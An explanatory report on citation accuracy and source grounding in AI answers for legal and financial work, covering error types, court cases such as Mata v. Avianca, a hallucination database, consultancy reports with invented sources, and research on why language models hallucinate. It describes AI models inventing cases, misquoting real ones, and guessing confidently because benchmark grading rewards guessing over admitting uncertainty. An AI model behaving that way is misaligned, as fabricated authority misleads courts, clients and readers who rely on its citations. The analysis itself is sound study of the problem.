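# Citation Accuracy and Source Grounding in AI Answers for Legal and Financial Work

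## What does it mean for a citation to be accurate and an answer to be grounded?

A citation identifies the source for a statement. In legal writing the source is usually a court decision, a statute or a regulation. In financial writing it is usually a company filing, an accounting record or a single figure in a table. Citation accuracy is the degree to which the cited sources exist, are identified by the right names and numbers, contain the exact words quoted and support the claims they are cited for. Lawyers, analysts, accountants and people representing themselves in court now use large language models (LLMs) for some of this writing. LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text and write by predicting what comes next.

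An LLM can produce a perfectly formed reference to a case that no court ever decided. This problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court in which lawyers had cited seven non-existent decisions. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that a public database of such incidents now has more than 2,290 entries. To reduce the problem, many professional tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents and then gives the model the passages it found to answer from. These answers usually link to real documents, so the reader has less reason to ask whether a source exists than whether it supports the claim.

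### What a citation is for

A legal citation gives the location of a source in abbreviated form. For example, *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, 490 U.S. 730 (1989), refers the reader to page 730 of volume 490 of the Supreme Court's official reports. A lawyer relying on a particular passage adds its page number, called a pincite. According to Martin's *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* (2013), a citation must identify the document and the relevant part of it, let readers find that part in whatever collection they have, and give enough information about the source for them to decide whether to look it up.

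That last job is easy to overlook because practiced readers learn to skip the references. Martin concedes that "citations are a bother until the reader wishes to follow one". A citation serves a reader who did not do the research and wants to test the claim, but also a busy reader who accepts the claim untested because testing it would be easy. Courts are designed to be readers of the second kind. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) explained that American courts take a case as the parties present it, and repeated an older line that judges "are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in the record".

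Financial writing works the same way, though less formally. A figure in an analyst's note comes from a specific row and column of a statement in a filing. *AS 1215*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees audits of public companies, requires auditors to keep records from which "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" can understand the evidence and conclusions, and can tell who did the work and when. (The quotation is from the version taking effect on December 15, 2026.) This property is generally called traceability, which means that a later reader can follow a claim back to its source and see how the answer came about. An AI answer needs more than a link to be traceable. Williams notes that a court considering sanctions may need to reconstruct the prompt, the input documents and the version of the tool.

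### Five ways a citation goes wrong

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors from real court filings into five types. The crudest is the non-existent citation, such as "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a plaintiff without a lawyer cited in a 2025 Nevada case. A mismatched case name is harder to notice because the reference leads to a real decision, but one with a different name. A lawyer in a Pennsylvania federal case cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.* as 2019 WL 1396975, but Westlaw, the commercial database that issues these numbers, lists a New York federal decision, *Dolberry v. Jakob*, under that one.

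An incorrect pincite gives the wrong page of the right case, such as 830 F.3d at 511 for a passage on page 514. The error matters when a reader has to find a single sentence in a long opinion. An Ohio federal court told a lawyer who had given no pincites that it would disregard case citations without them.

A verbatim misquote puts words in quotation marks that do not appear in the cited case. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two*, a Colorado case, attributed a quotation about the power of courts to punish bad-faith litigation to the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO*. Courts do cite *Chambers* on that power, but the quotation is not in the opinion. A misquote can therefore accompany a correct statement of law, which makes it easier to miss.

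Liu and colleagues call the remaining type content misrepresentation, in which the writer cites a real case for a holding it does not contain. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defense lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a 2007 Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but *Blackwell* does not address that point.

A non-existent citation and a mismatched name are both *hallucinated citations* because no real source matches the reference as written. A *misrepresented source* is a real document that does not say what the writer claims, as when a writer misquotes a case or misstates its holding. One brief can contain both. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, published an Oregon ruling on a brief with at least 15 fabricated case citations and at least nine false quotations, some attributed to real cases. The brief also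 misdescribed several real decisions.

Each type has a rough counterpart in finance. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks AI answers against company filings. The paper gives typical errors for six kinds of financial claim, and several of its examples fit the legal scheme.

| Error in a legal citation | Financial counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invented filing or rule | The answer refers to a regulatory requirement that no regulator issued |
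| Mismatched case name | Wrong company or period | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024", when the decline came in Q2 |
| Incorrect pincite | Wrong table cell | The reference points to the row above the figure |
| Verbatim misquote | Altered figure | Revenue of $42.3 billion, where the filing has $38.7 billion |
| Content misrepresentation | Unsupported conclusion | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year", when it grew 8% |

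The match is imperfect in two ways. First, figures have no synonyms. When Liu and colleagues made misquotes for their test set, they swapped one or two words for near-equivalents, so the sentence kept its meaning and only the wording was false. Changing $38.7 billion to $42.3 billion changes the claim. Second, finance depends heavily on derived figures, such as margins and growth rates, which may not appear in any table. To check one, a reader has to find the inputs and redo the arithmetic.

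### A source that opens and does not support the claim

The reply brief in a 2025 appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root, Inc.*, 711 F.2d 1287, a 1983 decision by the same court. According to the brief, that decision had reversed sanctions on a lawyer because the record lacked evidence of vexatious intent. The case exists, its name matches the reference, and a link to it would open the right document, but the court in *Lewis* affirmed the sanctions. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, listed this claim among five serious misstatements of law or fact in the brief, alongside 16 fabricated quotations. Elrod also observed that such errors now often involve false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases, whereas earlier filings cited cases that were easier to recognize as fake. This is a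 judge's impression rather than a count, though it fits the brief before the court.

Now take a financial sentence, "Gross margin was 62.4%", with a link to the income statement in a company's annual report. Suppose the statement shows revenue of $1,000 million and a cost of sales of $419 million. Gross margin is revenue minus cost of sales, divided by revenue:

(1,000 − 419) / 1,000 = 58.1%

The filing is genuine, the link works, and the linked page contains both inputs. The page doesn't show "58.1%", but a reader who glances at the table to check that it looks like the right one will probably be satisfied.

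In both examples, a quick check gives the wrong result. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain that a real check requires the user to open the source, read and understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the proposition. They consider errors of this kind potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. That seems right for a careful reader, who would catch an invented case within a minute, but a reader who opens no sources would miss both kinds of error.

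### Errors that no link reveals

A user can read the cited source in full and still miss an error in the answer. Lexis+ AI, one of the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The tool linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case is real, no court has overturned it, and it describes the *Casey* standard much as the answer did, so a careful reader would have found support for a rule that was no longer law.

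To catch this, the reader needs the authority's later history as well as its text. Commercial services sell that history. Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener, a large free collection of US opinions, doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. A litigant without a subscription can therefore use it to confirm that a case exists, but not to check whether a later court has overturned it.

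Restatements cause the same problem in finance. When a company corrects its published results, the earlier filing still shows the old figure, so anyone who copies it can cite the filing correctly but report an outdated number. Guo and colleagues built a system that uses the more recent filing when two conflict and flags the conflict. They also warn that the system's label "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the retrieved source, which may be wrong.

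The other hidden error is omission. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, separates errors of commission, such as inventing or misquoting a case, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a controlling decision. A New York judge has described a common form of omission as "jurisdictional slippage", in which AI-drafted filings omit appellate rulings that bind the court hearing the case. A financial answer can have the same flaw if it gets every debt figure right but leaves out the note disclosing that the company has breached its loan terms.

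Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot catch an omission even in principle, because nothing in the text points to what is absent, and that the only remedy is to redo the research. This is slightly too strong, since a specialist who already knows the controlling case will notice that it is missing, and opposing counsel may too. But they notice because they did the research earlier. A self-represented litigant, or a lawyer working outside a familiar field, lacks that knowledge.

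### Grounded, correct and faithful

Source grounding means tying each claim in an answer to a specific passage or table cell that supports it. Magesh and colleagues use the example of asking whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of yes that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision establishing the right, is grounded. The same answer is *ungrounded* if it has no citation, and *misgrounded* if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The answer is correct in all three cases, but only the citation to *Obergefell* lets the reader verify it.

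Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded. They class an ungrounded answer as merely incomplete because it makes no false assertion about any source. Vendors have used "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues argue that this is true only in that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be free of hallucinations. The objection is a good one, so two published hallucination rates are comparable only if they include the same types of error.

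"Grounded" also has two meanings. In computer science, it usually means that an answer follows the documents the system supplied, whatever their quality. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses the word in roughly this way and notes that a grounded response can still be incorrect if the source is wrong. Magesh and colleagues use a legal sense, in which the source must also be relevant, governing law. Suppose a user asks about Ohio law, the system retrieves a Texas decision, and the model summarizes it perfectly. A computer scientist may call the answer grounded, but a lawyer should call it misgrounded. The legal sense is more useful for professional work because the client needs the law that governs their problem.

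*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes citation correctness, meaning that the source supports the claim, from citation faithfulness, meaning that the model actually used the source to construct the claim. A citation can be correct but unfaithful if the model recalls an answer from its training and then attaches a document that happens to agree. This does not harm a user who is checking that one claim, but it means that a run of good citations is weaker evidence that the next one will be good. Nobody can determine faithfulness from the model's inputs and outputs alone, so the researchers had to examine its internal computation.

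### Trust, reliance and two ways of counting

Trust is an attitude toward a tool or the person using it, while reliance is the act of using the output. The two often occur together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A litigant with no lawyer or other help is in that position. The documents imposing duties on New York lawyers require verification, since law regulates what people do. Williams finds that these documents do not invoke trust at all.

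Appropriate reliance means accepting output that is right and rejecting output that is wrong. Williams measures it, for a given tool and task, by two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. One lawyer accepts them all, scoring 100% on the first rate and zero on the second. A colleague accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, scoring 90% and 75%. The five wrong answers the colleague accepted are *overreliance*, and the eight right answers the colleague rejected are *underreliance*. A single figure would obscure much of this, because if the tool were right 95 times in 100, a lawyer who accepted everything would end up with 95 right answers without exercising any judgment.

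Experimenters often use a narrower measure. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again, and the researchers count only the cases where either the first answer or the advice was right and the other was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows a scheme in which a participant who started out right can keep that answer or follow the AI's bad advice, and one who started out wrong can accept the AI's good advice or reject it. This design isolates the influence of the advice. It fits legal research less well, because a lawyer asking for authority on an unfamiliar point has no first answer. The participants differ too, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

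Two more measures apply to software that checks citations. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are wrong. *Recall* is the share of all wrong items that the checker flags. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, five of them false, and a checker flags eight, including four of the false ones. Its precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. The lawyer wastes time on four good citations, and one false citation goes to the court. A checker that flagged all 40 would have 100% recall but only 12.5% precision, and it wouldn't help the lawyer. Researchers often combine the two measures in an *F1 score*, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 62% for the first checker. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, though a missed false citation can harm a lawyer far more than a false alarm.

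The rate at which a person rejects wrong answers is equivalent to recall, so one can compare a human reviewer with a program on the same brief. Neither figure covers omissions. If the drafter failed to cite the controlling case, it is not among the 40 citations, and a checker can still score 100% on both measures.

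## How do false citations damage trust?

A false citation can make a court lose trust in a lawyer, clients lose trust in a firm, and users lose trust in an AI tool. The evidence is far better for lawyers than for firms or tools because judges give their reasons in public.

### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cases since

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to federal decisions through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT and cited cases it had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records what followed. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them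 to write to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion. He found bad faith largely because of how the lawyers behaved after they were challenged.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started the database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 after finding little data on how common they were. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 cases, with about 90% of the decisions dating from 2025. Eleven months later, on November 23, the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

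The growth now seems to be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November, and largely credits better AI models and tools for the slowdown. Late entries probably explain part of the drop. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, but it held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

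The running totals avoid that problem. One comes from Vaquill, a legal data vendor that analyzed the database file in October 2026.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | – | Bloomberg Government |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 | Charlotin |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 | Robert |

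These totals also suggest a slowdown, though only since October, and they depend on how much time Charlotin has to compile them. A decision can come months after the filing, so a quarter's count partly reflects the tools and habits of an earlier quarter.

Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in the database, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers grew from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 by mid-October 2026. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that self-represented people are the majority worldwide too.

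### What the database counts

Charlotin's entries are decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes a few decisions where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and calls including them a judgment call. An entry does not have to involve a punishment. Of the 587 US entries for lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 and a fine or fee award above $1 in 158, with a median of $3,000.

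The database misses false citations that nobody noticed, that a judge noticed and ignored, or that the parties sorted out without a written decision. It probably undercounts misrepresented sources more than invented ones, because misrepresentation is harder to spot. A fall in the count could therefore mean fewer errors, or a shift from invented sources to misrepresented ones.

Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, "all things considered". That may well be right, given how many documents courts receive, but a few cases can still change how judges and lawyers read all other filings.

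### A motion from Sullivan & Cromwell

On April 9, 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a federal bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, the firm told the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations. Its letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. The corrections change the volume, page and year for the decision *In re Soundview Elite*, the page numbers for several other cases, and words inside quotation marks. The firm said some of the errors seemed to come wholly or partly from human mistakes.

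Sullivan & Cromwell learned of the problem from another large firm, Boies Schiller Flexner. The partner who signed the letter had called that firm's lawyers to thank them and apologize.

The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual also required them to check every AI-generated citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow those rules. The firm's ordinary citation review, a separate safeguard that applies whether or not anyone has used AI, also missed the errors.

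The second failure is more worrying. A policy on AI depends on the person using the tool, who may be in a hurry, but a citation review exists to catch what that person got wrong. The firm did not tell the court which tool its lawyers had used or why the review had failed. (A later section deals with the time that checking takes.)

### Real cases, false law

Brinsa's November 2026 article, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who responded to a complaint about false quotations by deleting the quotation marks. On January 22 of that year, Richard Rollo, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in a dispute over legal fees, filed a brief in the state's Court of Chancery. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, Rollo's side admitted that they had revised the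 text with generative AI and had not verified the citations. They blamed a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief.

Will (2026), the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, examined that correction in a July 1 order. Counsel had removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision, for the idea that fiduciaries nearly always have a financial stake aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

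Correcting the brief by removing the quotation marks arguably made it worse. Anyone could have searched the opinion for the quoted words and seen that they were missing. To reject the same sentence as a paraphrase, a reader had to read the case and decide that the sentence wasn't a fair summary. The citation also looked more reliable because a lawyer had apparently just reviewed it.

Rollo's side then complained that the defendants should have raised the errors privately first, and insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer gives a court false citations. In November the judge ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. According to Brinsa, Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at the firm Richards, Layton & Finger and had drafted parts of the brief with Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, during a pilot. The firm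 had a written policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Will did not penalize the firm.

Brinsa stresses that the cited cases were real, but Will's order also mentions non-existent citations, so the original brief may have contained both real and non-existent cases. The plaintiffs still won the fee dispute in February, before Will had decided what to do about the errors. The errors harmed the court, which had to spend time on the citations as well as the dispute, and they damaged Rollo's standing as someone whose signature the court could rely on.

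In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarizes, the court found that someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. In a ruling published by The Volokh Conspiracy, a lawyer said he had mistakenly filed an early draft, before removing the quotation marks from passages he had turned into paraphrases. The judge refused to call that a drafting error. A federal prosecutor also blamed a mistaken draft but did not tell the court that an AI platform was behind the errors. According to Brinsa, the Justice Department's own investigators concluded that the prosecutor had knowingly violated the duty of candor.

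Each explanation describes the error as a typing or filing mistake, although nobody had compared the claims with the cases. Judges have noticed this, and the Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit said something similar in June 2026 when it suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months.

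### Why one false citation discredits the rest

A sensible judge who finds one false citation in a filing would trust the others less, though the lawyer may feel that the court should judge them on their merits. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 10% of filers do not check their citations, and that 7% of the citations in their filings are false. The other 90% do check, and only 0.1% of theirs are false. These rates are assumptions, chosen to make the reasoning easy to follow.

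A judge who knows nothing about a filer picks one citation at random. The chance that it is false is:

0.10 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0079, or about 0.8%

Now suppose it turns out to be false. Most false citations come from people who do not check, so the judge should now suspect that this filer is one of them. The chance of that has risen from 10% to:

0.007 / 0.0079 = 0.886, or about 89%

The chance that the next citation is false is then:

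0.886 × 0.07 + 0.114 × 0.001 = 0.062, or about 6%

That is nearly eight times the original figure, even though the judge has checked only one citation. The figure rose because the judge learned something about the filer, who is responsible for every citation.

The effect is larger over a whole brief. With 29 other citations, the chance that at least one is false rises from about 11% to about 78%. Trust also recovers slowly, because even a filer who never checks is right 93% of the time, so each correct citation the judge finds afterwards is weak evidence of care. The judge would have to find about 60 correct citations in a row to regain the original level of confidence, which is more than most briefs contain.

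One lawyer defended a set of filings by telling the court that about 90% of their citations were accurate. Above the Law reports that the court called this rate "simply unacceptable", even if the claim was true, and imposed a $5,000 sanction over at least 23 fabricated authorities in five filings. In the example above, a filer who is right 90% of the time does worse than the group that never checks.

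The example assumes that the judge chose the citation at random. If an opponent has checked all 30 citations and found exactly one false, the other 29 count in the filer's favor, and the chance that the filer does not check citations is only about 49%. An invented case should also lower a judge's confidence much more than a wrong page number, because careful people make mistakes with page numbers but almost never cite invented cases.

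Careless filers also make it harder for judges to trust careful lawyers. If everyone checked their citations, a judge reading a stranger's brief would face a 0.1% chance that any given citation was false. If one filer in ten is careless, the chance is 0.8%, and the judge can't tell from the first page whether the filer was careful. Using the Sullivan & Cromwell motion as an example, Barago (2026) concludes in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* that a lawyer can no longer assume that the other side's authorities exist or support the point.

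False citations create work, and some risk, for people who did not write them, because some judges now expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. ABA Journal describes a 2025 appeal in which the court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. The court refused to award fees to the other side's lawyers, who had not alerted it to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order.

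### Clients and their advisers

Outside the courts, the best-known errors come from large advisory firms. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on its welfare compliance system. An academic, Chris Rudge, had found citations of nonexistent publications and an invented quotation from a court judgment in the report.

According to Fortune (2025), a second Deloitte report cited made-up academic papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness and credited real researchers with work they had not done. The 526-page report was on health care staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, whose government released it in May. The Independent, a Canadian news outlet, exposed the errors in November. Deloitte Canada stood by the report's recommendations. That may be defensible for advice that rests on other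 evidence, but it is hard to accept for a cost-effectiveness conclusion based on made-up papers.

EY Canada and KPMG wrote their reports for a different audience, general business readers, so no client had paid for the research. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined a 44-page EY Canada report from late 2025 on fraud in customer loyalty programs. Of the report's 27 citations, 16 were hallucinated, according to the GPTZero news release cited in Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. EY Canada took the report off its website and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*.

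The EY report also shows how false sources can hide a contradiction. Its summary valued all loyalty points worldwide at $200 billion and said 30% to 50% of them were unused. A later page valued the unused points alone at $200 billion, which would make the total at least $400 billion. The reference list had a false source for each version, one attributed to Forbes and the other to McKinsey. GPTZero traced the McKinsey reference to a blog post published six months earlier, so EY's writers, or their software, had apparently copied a reference that someone else had made up.

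In October 2025, KPMG published a report on the use of AI in customer service. GPTZero checked its 45 citations and, according to Going Concern, found that five pointed accurately to real sources. Of the other 40, 28 cited a real source but paraphrased its title or added a false detail, and 12 were too vague or flawed to settle. The report's text had a more serious problem. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* describes false claims about how UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London use AI. All four organizations disputed the claims, the Financial Times verified the errors, and KPMG has removed the report.

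GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, and it promotes that software at the end of its EY article, so it benefits from high counts. The company says an employee checked the EY results by hand, and it publishes examples that readers can test. Some of its labels are debatable. For example, it marks one citation as hallucinated because the link is dead, while conceding that the publisher may have removed the article. For KPMG, the newspaper's checks and the organizations' objections are stronger evidence than the citation count.

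An academic, a news outlet and a software company found the errors in these four cases before the client or the publishing firm did. In court, the opposing party has a reason to check each citation, but a government department that commissions a report usually has nobody in that role. The client's trust can therefore last longer than it should, then disappear suddenly when an outsider finds the errors.

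It is unclear how much trust the firms lost. Consulting.ca argues that such errors threaten the credibility and business model of consultancies that have invested heavily in AI. This is plausible, because a client who suspects a chatbot wrote a report has little reason to pay a consultant's fee for it. But the argument is commentary, and Deloitte Australia's refund is a single case. Neither shows how many clients left or asked for more checks.

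### Users and their tools

Psychologists have tested how seeing software make mistakes affects people's trust in it. The best-known experiments predate LLMs. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which participants could watch a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether to tie their payment to the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

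If people treat AI research tools in this way, one false citation could drive a user away from a tool that is better than the alternative. But the comparison has limits. The experimenters told participants the results, so they could see how far each forecast had missed, while users get no such feedback on a false citation. A slightly inaccurate forecast is also a different kind of failure from a court case that does not exist.

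In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Reported incidents of false citations grew fastest during the same period. This suggests that bad publicity alone has not persuaded many young lawyers to stop using AI, but it does not show that they trust it. They may check everything it produces, or use it because their firm expects them to.

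Court records also do little to help users decide which tool to distrust, because they attach a lawyer's name to a false citation but usually don't name the tool that produced it. In 466 of the 587 US entries for lawyers that Vaquill counted, the field for the AI tool reads "Implied" or "Unidentified". Among the 117 that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Users can't rank the tools from these counts because they don't show how many people used each one without incident.

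False citations can also mislead users who have never seen the original error. GPTZero found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all repeated faulty claims from the EY report when asked about loyalty fraud. A Canberra Times article that referred to the report also ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. A user who followed the chatbot's link at the time would have reached a genuine document from a well-known firm, and would have had to check EY's own sources to discover the problem.

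## Why do language models produce false citations, and do newer models produce fewer?

A language model writing from memory predicts a citation piece by piece, like any other text, without looking the case up. The citation is usually well formatted but can be wrong in its details. Newer models make far fewer such errors than those of 2023, but the improvement has not been steady, and the newest model in the best comparison is from November 2025.

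### Building a citation from memory

Liu and colleagues give the example of *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). F.2d is a series of law reports covering federal appeals, and 767 is the pincite, the specific page being cited.

Training text contains so many citations in this form that a model learns the order of the parts. It also learns looser patterns: the pincite is a little higher than the first page, federal appeals court decisions appear in F.2d rather than a state series, and F.2d volumes in the high 990s date from 1993. The model can follow these patterns without knowing a particular case, so it can apply them just as well to a case that does not exist.

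The volume number 997 and page number 762 can't be worked out from the names Aves and Shah. A model writing from memory can reliably get those numbers right only if it stored them during training. *Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668, a landmark decision on the right to a competent defense lawyer, appears in so many documents that the correct numbers are by far the most likely to follow its name. A decision that later courts cited only twice appears in far fewer documents, so the model may give hundreds of page numbers about the same probability, yet it still has to write one. Each part of the citation also depends on what the model has already written, so a wrong volume tends to come with a year that matches it.

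One of Liu and colleagues' examples has this mixture of right and wrong. The citation reads *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993). The volume fits the year and the pincite fits the first page, but the reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Models get holdings wrong in a similar way. If a model has no reliable record of what a court decided, it will most likely continue "the court held that" with a holding that suits the surrounding argument. In a brief, that holding would help the client, which is the kind of error a hurried lawyer is least likely to question.

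### Arbitrary facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this intuition into a mathematical result. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Suppose a test consists half of true statements from the training data and half of random, plausible errors. The model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

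err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_test is the share of the test the model gets wrong, and |V| is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and is normally small after the first stage of training.

The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model classifies an error as true, it has given that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it classifies a true statement as false, it has given that statement too little probability, and when errors greatly outnumber true statements, nearly all of the missing probability goes to errors. The factor of two appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

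Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is tiny. A model that makes mistakes on 10% of a test of telling right dates from wrong ones will therefore produce false statements at least about 20% of the time. The page on which a case begins is a similar kind of fact, since a volume of law reports can have more than a thousand pages.

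*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier paper that opens with the problem of references to non-existent articles, gave a simpler rule for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This rule does not apply neatly to case law, because the citation for a published decision often appears in several databases and again in later opinions, so it is rarely seen exactly once. Models are still prone to errors on rare facts, but the rule does not give a minimum error rate for legal citations.

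The results also apply to a model after its first stage of training, before the company has trained it to behave as an assistant. The first stage trains the model only to match the text it has seen. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match that text poorly. Later training could teach the model to decline when it is unsure, so hallucination is not mathematically inevitable in a finished product.

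### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which amounts to asking for a citation. Each gave a different title and year, and none got the title or the year right.

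Some researchers blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions. One declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four of them right, and scores 64 while making 36 false statements. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second model would score only 28.

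Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would help while all the others reward guessing. Their account of the incentives is convincing, but they do not measure how much of the problem comes from grading and how much from missing knowledge. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which could stop rewarding guesses in its own training without waiting for benchmarks to change.

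Legal drafting probably makes models even more likely to guess. Briefs in the training data almost always cite an authority after each statement of law, and a user who ends a prompt with "cite relevant cases" is asking the model to do the same.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

The best-known early measurement is *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and Ho. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the study, reported that the researchers put more than 200,000 queries to each of three models. The queries ranged from who wrote an opinion to whether two cases conflict, and the models did worse on the more complex tasks. The Hill reported hallucination rates of 69% for GPT-3.5, 72% for Google's PaLM 2 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2.

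Some of the study's labels were too generous. For one task, the models had to state a case's main holding from its citation and year, and the researchers labeled each answer by whether two attempts agreed. A model can repeat the same mistake, so this method passed some wrong answers. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers against Westlaw. The original labels had passed 115 of them, but only 42 were free of hallucination. All these models are now obsolete, and the rates are useful mainly as a starting point.

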